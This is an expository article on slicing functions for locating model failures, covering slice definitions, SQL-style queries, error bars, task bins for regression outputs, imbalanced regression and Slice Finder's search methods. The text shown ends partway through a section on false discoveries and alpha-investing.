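# Slicing functions for finding where a model fails and directing repairs

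## Slices, slicing functions and the failures an average hides

In machine learning, slicing means dividing a model's test examples into subgroups and measuring the model's errors in each subgroup separately. A slice is a subset of examples that share a stated property, such as photographs taken at night or questions that ask for a count. A slicing function is the rule, program or model that determines whether an example belongs to a slice. Engineers compare slices to find where a model fails and to direct repairs, such as collecting more examples of the failing kind or correcting their labels.

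People usually measure a model by its average score over a whole test set, but that average can be a poor guide to the model's performance on any part of the set. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions overall, 83.4% of those that require fine visual distinctions, and 27.5% of those that require counting.

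*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays partly by whether the image shows a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

### The rule as a function and as a query

In its simplest form, a slicing function takes an input and returns yes or no. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) writes it as λ: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of possible inputs and 1 means the input belongs to the slice. The paper's example is a developer whose self-driving car fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer writes one function that separates night from day by pixel brightness, and another that uses an existing object detector to find bicycles. Neither is perfectly accurate (a dark tunnel might pass for night),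 so the paper treats a function's output as noisy evidence that an input belongs to the slice. For data in tables, the rule is usually a conjunction of conditions on columns, such as "country = DE and gender = Male" in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018).

Some slicing functions need the correct output as well as the input. To pick out "collapsed lungs without a chest drain", for example, the function needs the label for whether the lung has collapsed, which is what the model is trying to predict. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore define a slicing function as ψ: X × Y → {0, 1}, a rule that takes both the input and the correct output. A wider definition adds the model's output. *AIA²* (2026) explains that this helps when an algorithm forms the groups, because grouping by input alone ignores how the model behaves and grouping by prediction alone puts unrelated inputs together.

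The wider definition allows a function that reads both the correct output and the prediction and returns 1 exactly when the two differ. The resulting slice has an error rate of 100% but is useless, because its members may have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong. A useful slice therefore also needs coherence, the degree to which its members share one property that a person can describe.

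The same operation is familiar from databases. Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, describe slicing as a query and illustrate it with a table of 16 loan applicants. Each row holds an applicant's sex, age band, ethnicity and income, the correct output (1 if the applicant repaid the loan) and the model's prediction. Add a column called `error`, equal to 1 where the prediction is wrong, and a query for applicants aged 30 to 50 looks like this:

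```
SELECT   sex, COUNT(*) AS support, AVG(error) AS error_rate
FROM     test_set
WHERE    age = '30-50'
GROUP BY sex
```

The `WHERE` line filters the rows, `GROUP BY` groups the rest, and `AVG` averages each group's zeros and ones to give its error rate. `COUNT` gives the support, which is the number of examples in a slice. The query returns four men with an error rate of 50% and two women with an error rate of zero. Without the filter, it returns nine men at 33% and seven women at zero, while the error rate for all 16 applicants is 19%.

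Grouping by sex puts each applicant in exactly one group, so the groups' errors add up to the total. Other slices overlap. In the loan table, the model made three errors. Men aged 30 to 50 account for two and European men for two, because one misjudged applicant belongs to both slices. Adding up the errors in overlapping slices to estimate the gain from a set of repairs therefore counts some errors twice. Godfrey and colleagues produce many overlapping slices at once with a variant of the query, `GROUP BY CUBE`. This operator comes from the database paper *Data Cube* and computes every combination of values in the chosen columns, including sub-totals. Three columns allow 48 combinations even in this small table, and the number multiplies with each further column, so researchers turned to automatic search.

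### What the rule reads, and when it can read it

Slicing functions differ in the information they need, which determines whether anyone can apply them to a new case whose correct answer is unknown. Here, a task is the kind of output asked of the model, such as a class to recognise or a type of question to answer.

| Slice by | Example | When membership is known |
|---|---|---|
| Input characteristic | Images taken at night | As soon as the input arrives |
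| Task | Questions that ask for a count | As soon as the request arrives, if the wording reveals the task |
| Predicted output | Applicants the model approves | After the model runs, before the correct answer is known |
| Correct output | Applicants who repay | Only once someone has established the answer |

In the loan table, slicing by correct output shows that the model turned down two of the four applicants who repaid, while slicing by predicted output shows that one of the three applicants it approved did not repay. A real bank could list its approved applicants the same day, but it could list those who repaid only after the loans fell due, and it would not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

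The boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. If the task is to predict a number and evaluators slice by intervals of the correct value, they can't assign an example to a slice until they know that value. Even a rule that reads only the input may be impractical once the model is in use. Chen and colleagues allow for functions that are too slow to run on every new case or that rely on private records. When a rule reads predictions, *Zeno*, an evaluation tool from Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), reruns it for every model. A rerun can move examples into or out of the slice, so the scores before and after a repair may cover different examples.

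In practice, people slice by what is easy to compute. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 slicing criteria. Subject domain (65 uses) and text length (61) were the most common, ahead of task (27) and language (20). The form of the model's output, such as yes/no, appeared 15 times. Almost all the criteria came from existing annotations or a few lines of Python.

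### A slice of 40 cases

If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and 16 of its 50 errors fall in a slice of 40 cases, its error rate is 40% (16/40) inside the slice and 3.5% (34/960) outside it. The gap, meaning the difference in error rate between a slice and the remaining examples, is 36.5 percentage points. The slice contains 4% of the cases and 32% of the errors.

Papers differ in what they compare a slice with. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with the remaining examples, and in experiments with trained models they required a difference of 10 points of accuracy before they counted a slice as failing. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole population, and *AutoSlicer* (2022) offers a comparison with the whole dataset or with a second model on the same slice. If the slice makes up a share p of the data,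 its difference from the whole set equals (1 − p) times the gap between the slice and the remaining examples. For a small slice the two figures are close, such as 35 points and 36.5. For the men in the loan table, who are more than half the data, the gap of 33 points shrinks to 15, because their own errors raise the average error rate they are compared with.

A perfect repair of the 40-case slice would remove 16 errors and lift overall accuracy from 95% to 96.6%. This gain of 1.6 points, the slice's share of the test set multiplied by its error rate, is the most that any repair confined to the slice can add. The limit would change if these cases were more or less common in real use. If they made up 20% of real use, the same error rates would produce nearly 11% error overall, and a perfect repair would add 8 points. Some slices, such as cyclists at night, deserve attention whatever their share.

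The 40% error rate comes from only 40 cases, and another 40 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For an error rate p measured on n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score that counts answers as right or wrong. Here it is √(0.4 × 0.6/40) = 0.077, or about 8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 25% to 55%. The slice's true error rate is therefore quite uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the 3.5% found elsewhere.

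The relevant sample size is the 40 cases in the slice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the size of a large benchmark to justify error bars on its sub-tasks. They also found the formula too optimistic for small sets. In simulated tests of 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, as it did for the seven women in the loan table, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which a standard statistics library computes and which stays sensible when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For the 40-case slice it runs from 26% to 55%, almost the same as the formula's interval. For the seven women it runs from 65% to 100%, which includes the 67% measured for men, so the loan table illustrates the method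 but is not evidence of a difference between the sexes.

Whether a slice counts as a finding can depend on its support. *FreaAI* (2021) gives the example of a slice with 14 of 21 predictions correct, which is too small for statistical significance. A slice with 28 of 42 correct has the same accuracy but would be significant. In *HumanSightBench*, the groups range from 10 to 484 questions, so one more solved question raises the score by 10 points in the smallest group and by 0.2 points in the largest.

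All of this assumes that the cases are independent and that someone chose the slice before looking at the errors. Forty questions about the same four passages carry less information than forty unrelated questions, and on one reading test Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard error. Searching many slices for the worst one violates the second assumption.

### Measuring, repairing and measuring again

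Slicing is one step in a cycle of measuring the model, slicing the results, diagnosing the failure, repairing it and measuring again. *HiBug2* (2025) compares the search for failing slices to failure analysis in engineering and connects it with repair in a closed loop. Each measurement has to use examples the model did not train on. As Yu and colleagues point out, a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there reveal little about how it will do on new examples.

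Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a fictional data scientist at a company that makes a voice assistant. She filters recordings by loudness and finds that the transcription model does much worse on quiet ones. When she adds white noise to the recordings, the errors rise sharply. She trains new models on new and altered data and finds that accuracy has improved on noisy recordings but is getting worse on quiet ones from one model to the next. She then adds a test that requires accuracy above 65% on every loudness slice.

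Diagnosis usually starts from a handful of mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe an engineer who sees a toxicity classifier flag a few harmless comments that mention Muslims. The engineer suspects a systematic fault and can test for it with a slicing function that gathers the other comments that mention Muslims. Any statistical model makes a few errors, but a high error rate across the whole slice would support the suspicion.

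Remeasuring after a repair is difficult because a real improvement can be nearly invisible in the average. Suppose a repair halves the errors in the 40-case slice, from 16 to 8, and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points. If the old and new models are each tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, too large to distinguish the gain from chance variation. Miller recommends running both models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, which here reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. The repair is much clearer within the slice, where the error rate falls by 20 points. The other 960 cases also need checking, because eight new errors among them would cancel the overall gain while raising the error rate outside the slice only from 3.5% to 4.4%.

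### Why a gap does not give its cause

A gap shows where the errors are but not why they occur, and the slice's description can suggest the wrong cause. The training data may contain too few such cases or label them badly, or the model may have learned to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, as with the chest drains. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026), whose method is designed to find subgroups that can be interpreted causally, still advises treating these subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

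A model may score worse on one group even when nothing is wrong with it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible predictor will in general score differently on different groups, because some groups have harder cases. Suppose, for example, that in every group 40% of people with a high reading on a blood test have a disease, and 10% of people with a low reading do. A model that must answer yes or no from the reading alone makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "no". Its error rate is 34% in a group where 80% of people have high readings and 16% in a group where 20% do. The gap is 18 points, even though the model gives the same answer to people with the same reading.

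Among people with the same reading, the error is the same in both groups, either 40% or 10% depending on the reading, so the overall gap comes from the groups' different mixes of readings. Pfohl and colleagues propose making controlled comparisons like this alongside the plain ones and writing down the assumptions about how the groups differ. More training data of the same kind would not reduce this gap, but a further measurement on each patient might.

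The same doubt applies to the low counting scores in *HumanSightBench*. Su and colleagues screened out ambiguous questions and questions answerable without the image, but they note that a wrong answer can still come from a misread task, faulty reasoning, the answer format or a mistake by the model that graded it. They leave it to a training experiment to test whether more counting examples would help.

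## Cutting continuous outputs into task bins

A classifier's test set can be divided by class, such as "loan repaid". A regression model predicts a number, such as a person's age or the amount of dust in the air, so its test set has no classes to divide by. Its errors are also a matter of degree. In *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023) look for failing slices by first marking whether each prediction equals the correct answer, and they restrict the method to classifiers. Almost every regression prediction would be marked wrong, since a predicted age of 34.2 is hardly ever exactly right.

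A continuous output has no classes, so evaluators can divide it into intervals, called task bins, and treat each one as a separate task. Given edges e₀ < e₁ < … < e_B, the slicing function for bin b returns 1 when e_{b−1} ≤ y < e_b and 0 otherwise. A model that estimates age then gets one score for children and another for people over 80.

### Choosing the quantity, the edges and the score

The evaluator first decides which number to bin. Binning by the true value shows how well the model does on cases whose outcomes fall in a certain range, while binning by the prediction shows how far to trust the model when its output falls in a certain range. The evaluator can also bin by the residual, which is the true value minus the prediction. This groups, for example, all the cases that the model overestimated by more than 20 units, so that someone can look for a property they share. The error in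 such a bin is not a finding, because the cases were chosen by their error.

The next choice is where to put the bin edges. Suppose 1,000 air-quality readings run from 0 to 1,000, and 900 of them lie below 200. Ten bins of equal width put those 900 readings in two bins and leave 100 readings for the other eight. Ten quantile bins hold 100 readings each, but the last one stretches from 200 to 1,000 and averages dusty days with dangerous ones. Edges can also follow thresholds with a practical meaning, such as the level at which a city issues a health warning, but this doesn't control how many readings each bin holds. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) sets the bin width to the smallest difference that matters for the task, which is one year for ages.

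A formula can also set the bin width. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (Puetz, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses the Freedman–Diaconis rule, w = 2 × IQR × N^(−1/3), where IQR is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the values and N is the number of test cases. With 5,048 test cases, each bin is about 12% of the IQR. The rule prevents people from adjusting the edges until the results look good, but bins far from the middle can still be nearly empty.

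The last two steps are to cross the bins with input characteristics and to score each cell with a numerical error. As a query, with bins 50 units wide and the measuring site as the input characteristic:

```
SELECT   FLOOR(true_value / 50) * 50       AS bin_start,
         site,
         COUNT(*)                          AS support,
         AVG(ABS(prediction - true_value)) AS mean_abs_error,
         AVG(prediction - true_value)      AS bias
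FROM     test_set
GROUP BY bin_start, site
```

The mean absolute error is in the units of the output. The bias keeps the sign of the errors, so it shows whether the model's predictions tend to be too high or too low. Many tools instead report the mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. With squared errors, one outlier can dominate the score in a bin with few cases, so Puetz and colleagues prefer absolute errors.

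### What edges and small cells cost

Bins should group cases, but predictions should be scored on the original numbers, because scoring by bin can count a better prediction as an error and a worse one as a success. For example, with one bin below 50 and another from 50 to 100, a prediction of 51 for a true value of 49 is off by 2 but lands in the wrong bin, while a prediction of 99 for a true value of 51 is off by 48 but lands in the right one.

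The choice of bin edges can affect the measured error. Suppose a bin from 600 to 700 holds five cases with errors of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 110, and the last has a true value of 695. The mean absolute error is 30. Moving the upper edge to 690 excludes only that last case and lowers the mean to 10. Repeating the analysis with shifted edges takes little work and shows which results depend on where the edges fall.

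In the letter *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) objected to a cancer study that had derived its cut-off from the data. Altman recommended fixing the groups without examining the data, and noted that many statisticians prefer three or more groups to two because they can reveal a non-linear trend. Using only two bins can also hide a pattern in model errors, because a model that does badly at both ends of its output range and well in the middle can score equally in the lower and upper halves.

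Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help doctors and that groups help in tables, but argue that statistical analysis doesn't need them. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* adds that using only two categories loses the most information. It accepts a split at a percentile chosen in advance as unbiased, unlike a cut-point picked because it gave the smallest p-value. For slicing, this suggests using bins to report where errors lie, but plotting error against the continuous value before concluding that error changes at a bin edge.

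Crossing bins with other characteristics quickly reduces the number of cases in each cell. Ten bins crossed with four groups make 40 cells, so 1,000 cases spread evenly leave 25 in each. If 80% of the predictions in a cell fall within an acceptable distance of the truth, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Two such cells would have to differ by about 22 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

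Real cases do not spread evenly across bins. An example in the documentation of *sliceMetrics*, a MATLAB function MathWorks released in 2026, tests a fuel-economy model on 196 cars, grouped by two decades and three weight ranges. This bins an input rather than the output, but the cases are just as unevenly spread, with 64, 53, 36, 32, 11 and 0 cars in the six cells. The 11 mid-weight cars from the 1980s had a mean squared error of 64.6, while no other cell exceeded 31. After the model was retrained with 500 synthetic cars, the error on those 11 cars fell to 24.2.

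Over all 196 cars, the mean squared error fell from 17.5 to 15.2, and nearly all of that drop came from the 11 cars. The error on the other 185 stayed at 14.7 because gains on light cars from the 1980s cancelled losses on cars from the 1970s. A single car whose prediction went from 21 miles per gallon off to exactly right could account for the entire improvement. The table of cell averages cannot show whether that happened, so the individual errors need to be checked in a cell this small.

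### Why a calibrated model looks biased at the extremes

A more serious problem arises even with unlimited data. Suppose the outcome is Y = S + N, where S is the part that the input determines and N is the rest. Let S and N be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ½, so that Y is standard normal. The best model predicts S. It explains half the variance and is calibrated, meaning that the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction.

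Now select the cases whose true value was 2. Some had S = 2 and N = 0, while others had S = 1 and N = 1, a moderately high signal with a push from chance. The density of a pair is proportional to exp(−S² − N²), which makes the second combination e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the first. The average prediction for these cases follows from the standard formula for two jointly normal quantities:

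E[S | Y = y] = Cov(S, Y)/Var(Y) × y = (½ / 1) × y = y/2

At a true value of 2, the average prediction is 1.

| Cases selected | Mean true value | Mean prediction | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value is 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| True value is −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Prediction is 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who bins by true value would find two error slices, one at each end, and might collect more training data for both. The data would not help, since the model already uses all the information in the input. The model also predicts values above 2 in only 0.23% of cases, while 2.3% of outcomes are above 2, which can make it seem unable to predict high values.

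The size of the effect depends on how much of the variance is predictable. If a share σ² is unpredictable, the mean prediction at a true value of y is (1 − σ²)y. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives this result for forecasts. When the model explains 95% of the variance, the mean prediction at a true value of 2 is 1.9, and the distortion hardly matters.

### The forecaster's dilemma

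Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases by outcome can also rank the wrong model first. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasts. The best possible forecast explains a third of the variance in the outcomes. The second always predicts the overall average of zero, and the third, which they call the extremist, always adds 2.5 to the best forecast.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, outcomes above 1.64 |
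|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores best on outcomes above 1.64, which are the top 5%. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters therefore does best by always predicting disaster, which is the dilemma of the title. The paper's examples include the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, and the scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same selection in everyday business, where a shop runs out of strawberries by midday and people then ask whether anyone had predicted the demand. It also points out that sorting pairs of predictions and outcomes by outcome biases the evaluation, even if none are discarded.

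Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast. For forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, they also offer a score that emphasises extremes while still counting every case. At every threshold z, it compares the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z with what happened (1 if the outcome was at most z, 0 if not). It then adds up the squared differences, with more weight on high thresholds. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the best forecast scored 0.018, the constant one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

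### When to bin by true value

Binning by true value is correct when the question is about outcomes. For example, a health authority may need to know how far the estimates fell short, on average, on days when the air was dangerous, whatever the reason. That shortfall is real even if the model was calibrated, so it does not by itself show a fault that better training would remove. Binning the same cases by prediction is a simple way to check for such a fault.

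True-value bins are also safe when chance plays little part in the outcome. COCO, a widely used benchmark for detecting objects in photographs, scores small, medium and large objects separately, with edges at areas of 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. Chance has little effect on an object's measured area in the image, so a detector that misses small objects has a real weakness with them. An object's bin still depends on the image's resolution. Doubling the image's width and height turns a small object of 30 × 30 pixels into a medium one of 60 × 60.

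Finally, the evaluator may want a model that serves every value equally, however rare it is in the data. That changes which predictions are best. In the example with half the variance explained, the calibrated prediction is S. If true values were spread evenly over a wide range instead of clustering around zero, the best prediction from the same information would be 2S. Multiplying the predictions by different factors gives these mean squared errors:

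| Prediction | All cases, as they occur | Cases with true value 0 | Cases with true value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 × S | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 2 × S | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the predictions helps only when the true value lies beyond about 1.73 in either direction, which covers 8% of cases. It makes predictions worse in the other 92%, and overall it does no better than predicting zero for everyone. The middle row shows the average of the other two predictions, which adds much less error in ordinary cases.

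Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2025) found the same pattern in *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, which compared remedies for rare values on 10 synthetic and 42 real datasets. Most remedies improved predictions for rare values but worsened those for frequent ones, and larger gains came with larger losses. Combining a model trained with a remedy and one trained without it reduced the damage. *Dist Loss* (2024) trains a model to match the distribution of its predictions to that of the true values while keeping individual errors low, and reports better accuracy for rare values. In the example above, matching only the spreads would mean multiplying S by about 1.41, which is close to the middle row.

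### What imbalanced regression found in sparse bins

Yang and colleagues made true-value bins the standard way to evaluate models on rare values. They define deep imbalanced regression as training a neural network on data in which some values are rare or absent, then testing it on data balanced over the whole range. Their largest face dataset has 191,500 training images in one-year age bins, each containing 1 to 7,149 images. They call bins with more than 100 training examples many-shot, those with 20 to 100 medium-shot, and those with fewer than 20 few-shot.

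An ordinary network had a mean absolute error of 7.2 years in the many-shot bins, 15.1 in the medium-shot bins and 26.3 in the few-shot bins, but 8.1 overall. An overall error that low means few-shot cases make up at most about 4% of the test images, so the worst failures barely affected the average even though the test set was built for balance. The best remedy reduced the few-shot error to 22.2 years and left the many-shot error at 7.2.

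A low count in one bin matters less when the neighbouring bins are full. Yang and colleagues trained one network to recognise 100 kinds of object and another to estimate ages from 0 to 99, with examples distributed identically across the classes and the ages. Error correlated strongly with the number of examples for objects (−0.76) but less so for ages (−0.47), since a model also learns about age 40 from photographs of people aged 41. When they smoothed each age's count with those of its neighbours, the correlation strengthened to −0.83. They propose weighting each training example by the inverse of this smoothed count and smoothing the network's internal features across neighbouring ages.

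Bins with more examples did not always have lower error. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, the ordinary model's mean squared error was 0.85 in many-shot bins, 1.52 in medium-shot bins and 0.98 in few-shot bins. A small number of examples is therefore a reason to suspect a bin, but its error must be measured to confirm that the model does poorly there.

Researchers have also applied the same design to language models that read images. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) includes a test in which a model estimates children's skeletal age from hand X-rays. The 12,528 training images keep their natural imbalance, while the 1,508 test images are balanced across age bins. The model must reply with only a number.

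Puetz and colleagues criticise the three-way division because its thresholds come from classification, where classes are fixed, and become arbitrary when the bin width is a choice. With 30 photographs per year of age, an age is medium-shot in one-year bins but many-shot in five-year bins. The division also yields three scores with no rule for weighing them. They instead use a balanced error, which averages the error within each equal-width bin and then across bins, so every bin counts equally.

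On a Beijing dataset of airborne particles known as PM10, the baseline network had a mean absolute error of 54.7 over all cases and 242.1 with bins weighted equally. At readings above 600, it did little better than always predicting the median. For the charge level of a battery, where the values are spread almost evenly, the two errors differed by only 6%. The few-shot score can also understate the error on the worst cases. For the finer particles called PM2.5, the few-shot region runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most of its cases lie near the lower end, so its error of 159.8 was lower than the 185.3 with bins weighted equally.

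Puetz and colleagues also trained each model ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the data and the split between training and validation. The fewer cases a bin had, the more its error varied between runs, with rank correlations from −0.57 to −0.95 across the nine datasets. The best remedies did not remove this pattern. If a model is trained only once before a repair and once after it, the results may therefore show a change in a rare bin that another seed would reverse.

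Some of the error in the tails may be impossible to remove. Puetz and colleagues estimated the noise in the labels by finding the 20 training cases with the most similar inputs to each case and dividing the variance of their true values by the variance of the whole dataset. A result near 0 means that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. For PM10 it was about 0.1 at low readings and above 3.5 at the highest. A calibrated model would be expected to underestimate such days, so the balanced error of 242.1 combines what the network failed to learn with what could not be predicted from its inputs. Weighting by smoothed counts reduced the balanced error on PM10 by about 31%, so at least part of it was avoidable, but this weighting also increased errors at common readings.

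Balanced scores also need a rule for empty bins. *On Imbalanced Regression with Hoeffding Trees* (2026) emphasises rare values by weighting each bin in proportion to one minus its share of the examples. This formula would give an empty bin the largest weight, so evaluators have to treat empty bins separately.

### Bins that adapt to the data

The right number of bins depends on their purpose. *Improve Representation for Imbalanced Regression through Geometric Constraints* (2025) uses bins during training as points to interpolate between, and the method's error in estimating age fell from 7.44 years with 10 bins to 7.22 with 100. Evaluation favors fewer bins, because each extra bin leaves fewer examples in the others.

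*Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) derives the bin edges from the data. Its procedure starts with all the training cases in one bin and fits a straight-line model from the inputs to the output. If the model explains at least a chosen share of the variance (R²), the procedure keeps the bin. Otherwise it splits the bin at its mean and repeats the test on each part. It discards any part with fewer than a minimum number of cases, which is the larger of a fixed fraction of the dataset and one divided by the peak density of the output. Setting this minimum too low produces many small, noisy bins, while setting it too high merges rare values with common ones. The full method, which also resamples and reweights the data, improved predictions on 16 benchmark datasets.

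The procedure has some awkward properties as a way to define slices for evaluation. The minimum slice size changes with the unit of measurement because density does, so a peak density of 0.02 per year of age gives a minimum of 50 cases, while the same data in months gives 600. Splitting can also lower R², because a narrower range leaves less variance to explain. In the earlier example, a straight line explains 50% of the variance over all cases, 27% among outcomes above zero and about 7% among outcomes between 0 and 1. If the procedure required 60%, it would keep splitting until the pieces fell below the minimum size, and then discard them. Rare values would be among the first discarded, since their pieces start out smallest.

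## Searching tables for failing combinations of features, 2018 to 2022

A model can fail on a combination of features that no engineer thought to check. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* points out that engineers often lack the domain knowledge to list every important subgroup, even after exploring the data at length. Tools at the time, such as Google's TensorFlow Model Analysis, computed scores only for the slices that a person selected.

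Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A table with 14 columns and 10 possible values in each allows 140 slices with one condition, 9,100 with two and 364,000 with three. If a slice can have any number of conditions, each column is either fixed to one of its 10 values or left free, which allows 11¹⁴ combinations, or about 380 trillion. Slice Finder, SliceLine and AutoSlicer, which appeared between 2018 and 2022, search this space automatically. They use different criteria for which slices to report and different methods to avoid reporting slices that look bad by chance.

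### How Slice Finder defines a problem

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* presents Slice Finder, a tool that describes each slice as a conjunction of feature values. It favors short descriptions because people can understand and act on them. It first cuts numeric columns into intervals, so its results depend on the bin edges. In columns with very many categories, it keeps the most frequent ones and pools the rest.

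The paper's main example is a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The paper measures the model's error by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.693.

| Slice | Log loss | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
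| Everyone | 0.35 | 30,000 | – |
| Men | 0.41 | 20,000 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.22 | 10,000 | −0.29 |
| Professional specialists | 0.45 | 4,000 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.44 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 0.49 | 1,600 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 0.56 | 400 | 0.33 |

The overall log loss of 0.35 is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 70% every time. The model's loss on people with doctorates is equivalent to a probability of 57%.

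The last column measures the size of the gap. For a slice S and the remaining examples S′, the effect size is

φ = √2 × (mean loss in S − mean loss in S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

where σ² is the variance of the individual losses. If losses vary equally in both groups, φ is simply the gap in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Professional specialists have a higher log loss than men but a smaller effect size, because the comparison groups differ. Men's 0.41 compares with 0.22 for women, while the specialists' 0.45 compares with about 0.33 for everyone else.

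The effect size doesn't depend on how many people are in the slice, so Slice Finder also requires statistical significance. It uses Welch's t-test, which suits groups of unequal size and variance:

t = (mean loss in S − mean loss in S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|)

Here |S| is the support. If losses vary equally in both groups, the 400 people with doctorates have a t of about 6.6, far above the threshold of about 1.6 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With only 20 such people and the same losses, t would be about 1.5, which is not significant. In large groups, even a very small difference can be significant. If the 30,000 people fell into two halves whose mean losses differed by 0.02, the difference would be significant with an effect size of only about 0.03.

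The user chooses a minimum effect size and the number of slices to return. Slice Finder then lists the slices that pass both tests, sorted first by fewest conditions and then by largest size. It leaves out any slice that adds conditions to one that already qualifies.

### Searching by tree and by lattice

One of Slice Finder's two search methods trains a decision tree to separate the examples that the model gets wrong from those it gets right. Each branch of the tree is a slice. Training is fast, but a tree puts every example in exactly one branch, so it can find at most one of two failing slices that overlap. Its later branches also tend to be small and hard to describe. On the census data, the tree's second slice took four conditions to describe and contained seven people.

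The other method searches a lattice, in which every slice connects to the slices that add one condition to it:

1. Compute the effect size of every slice with one condition.
2. Put the slices that reach the minimum effect size in a queue, largest first, and set the others aside.
3. Test the queued slices for significance. Report those that pass and set the others aside.
4. If the list is still too short, add one condition to each slice that was set aside, skip any that fall inside a reported slice, and repeat.

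The first five slices from the lattice search on the census data were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and two groups with specific capital gains (94 and 67). There are 13,869 husbands and wives in total, so the first three slices mostly cover the same people. Slice Finder keeps all three because its rule against repetition compares the slices' descriptions, not their members. People with doctorates do not appear in the list. Their effect size of 0.33 is below the minimum of 0.4 used in several of the paper's experiments.

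Nobody knows all the true failures in real data, so the tool's developers planted some. They picked random slices, flipped each label in them with a probability of 50%, and checked which search recovered the affected examples. Lattice search did better than the tree on both synthetic and census data, and simple clustering did much worse. A sample of 1/128 of the census data, or about 230 people, was enough to recover most of the slices found in the full data. Real weaknesses may be harder to detect than the planted ones, which made about half the labels in each slice wrong. The developers did not use the slices they found to repair a model, and they left testing whether the slices help users to future work.

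### False alarms and alpha-investing

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a harmless slice one time in 20. Across eight independent tests of harmless slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and across 100 it is over 99%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If each test detects a real correlation 80% of the time, an analyst makes about 13 discoveries, and about five of them are false.

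The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight tests, each slice must reach p ≤ 0.00625. With all 373,240 slices of up to three conditions in the 14-column table, the threshold falls to about 0.0000001, which many real failures would not meet. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × 0.05/m, and accepts the first k. This limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Both methods require the number of tests in advance, but Slice Finder's users can ask for more slices at any time.

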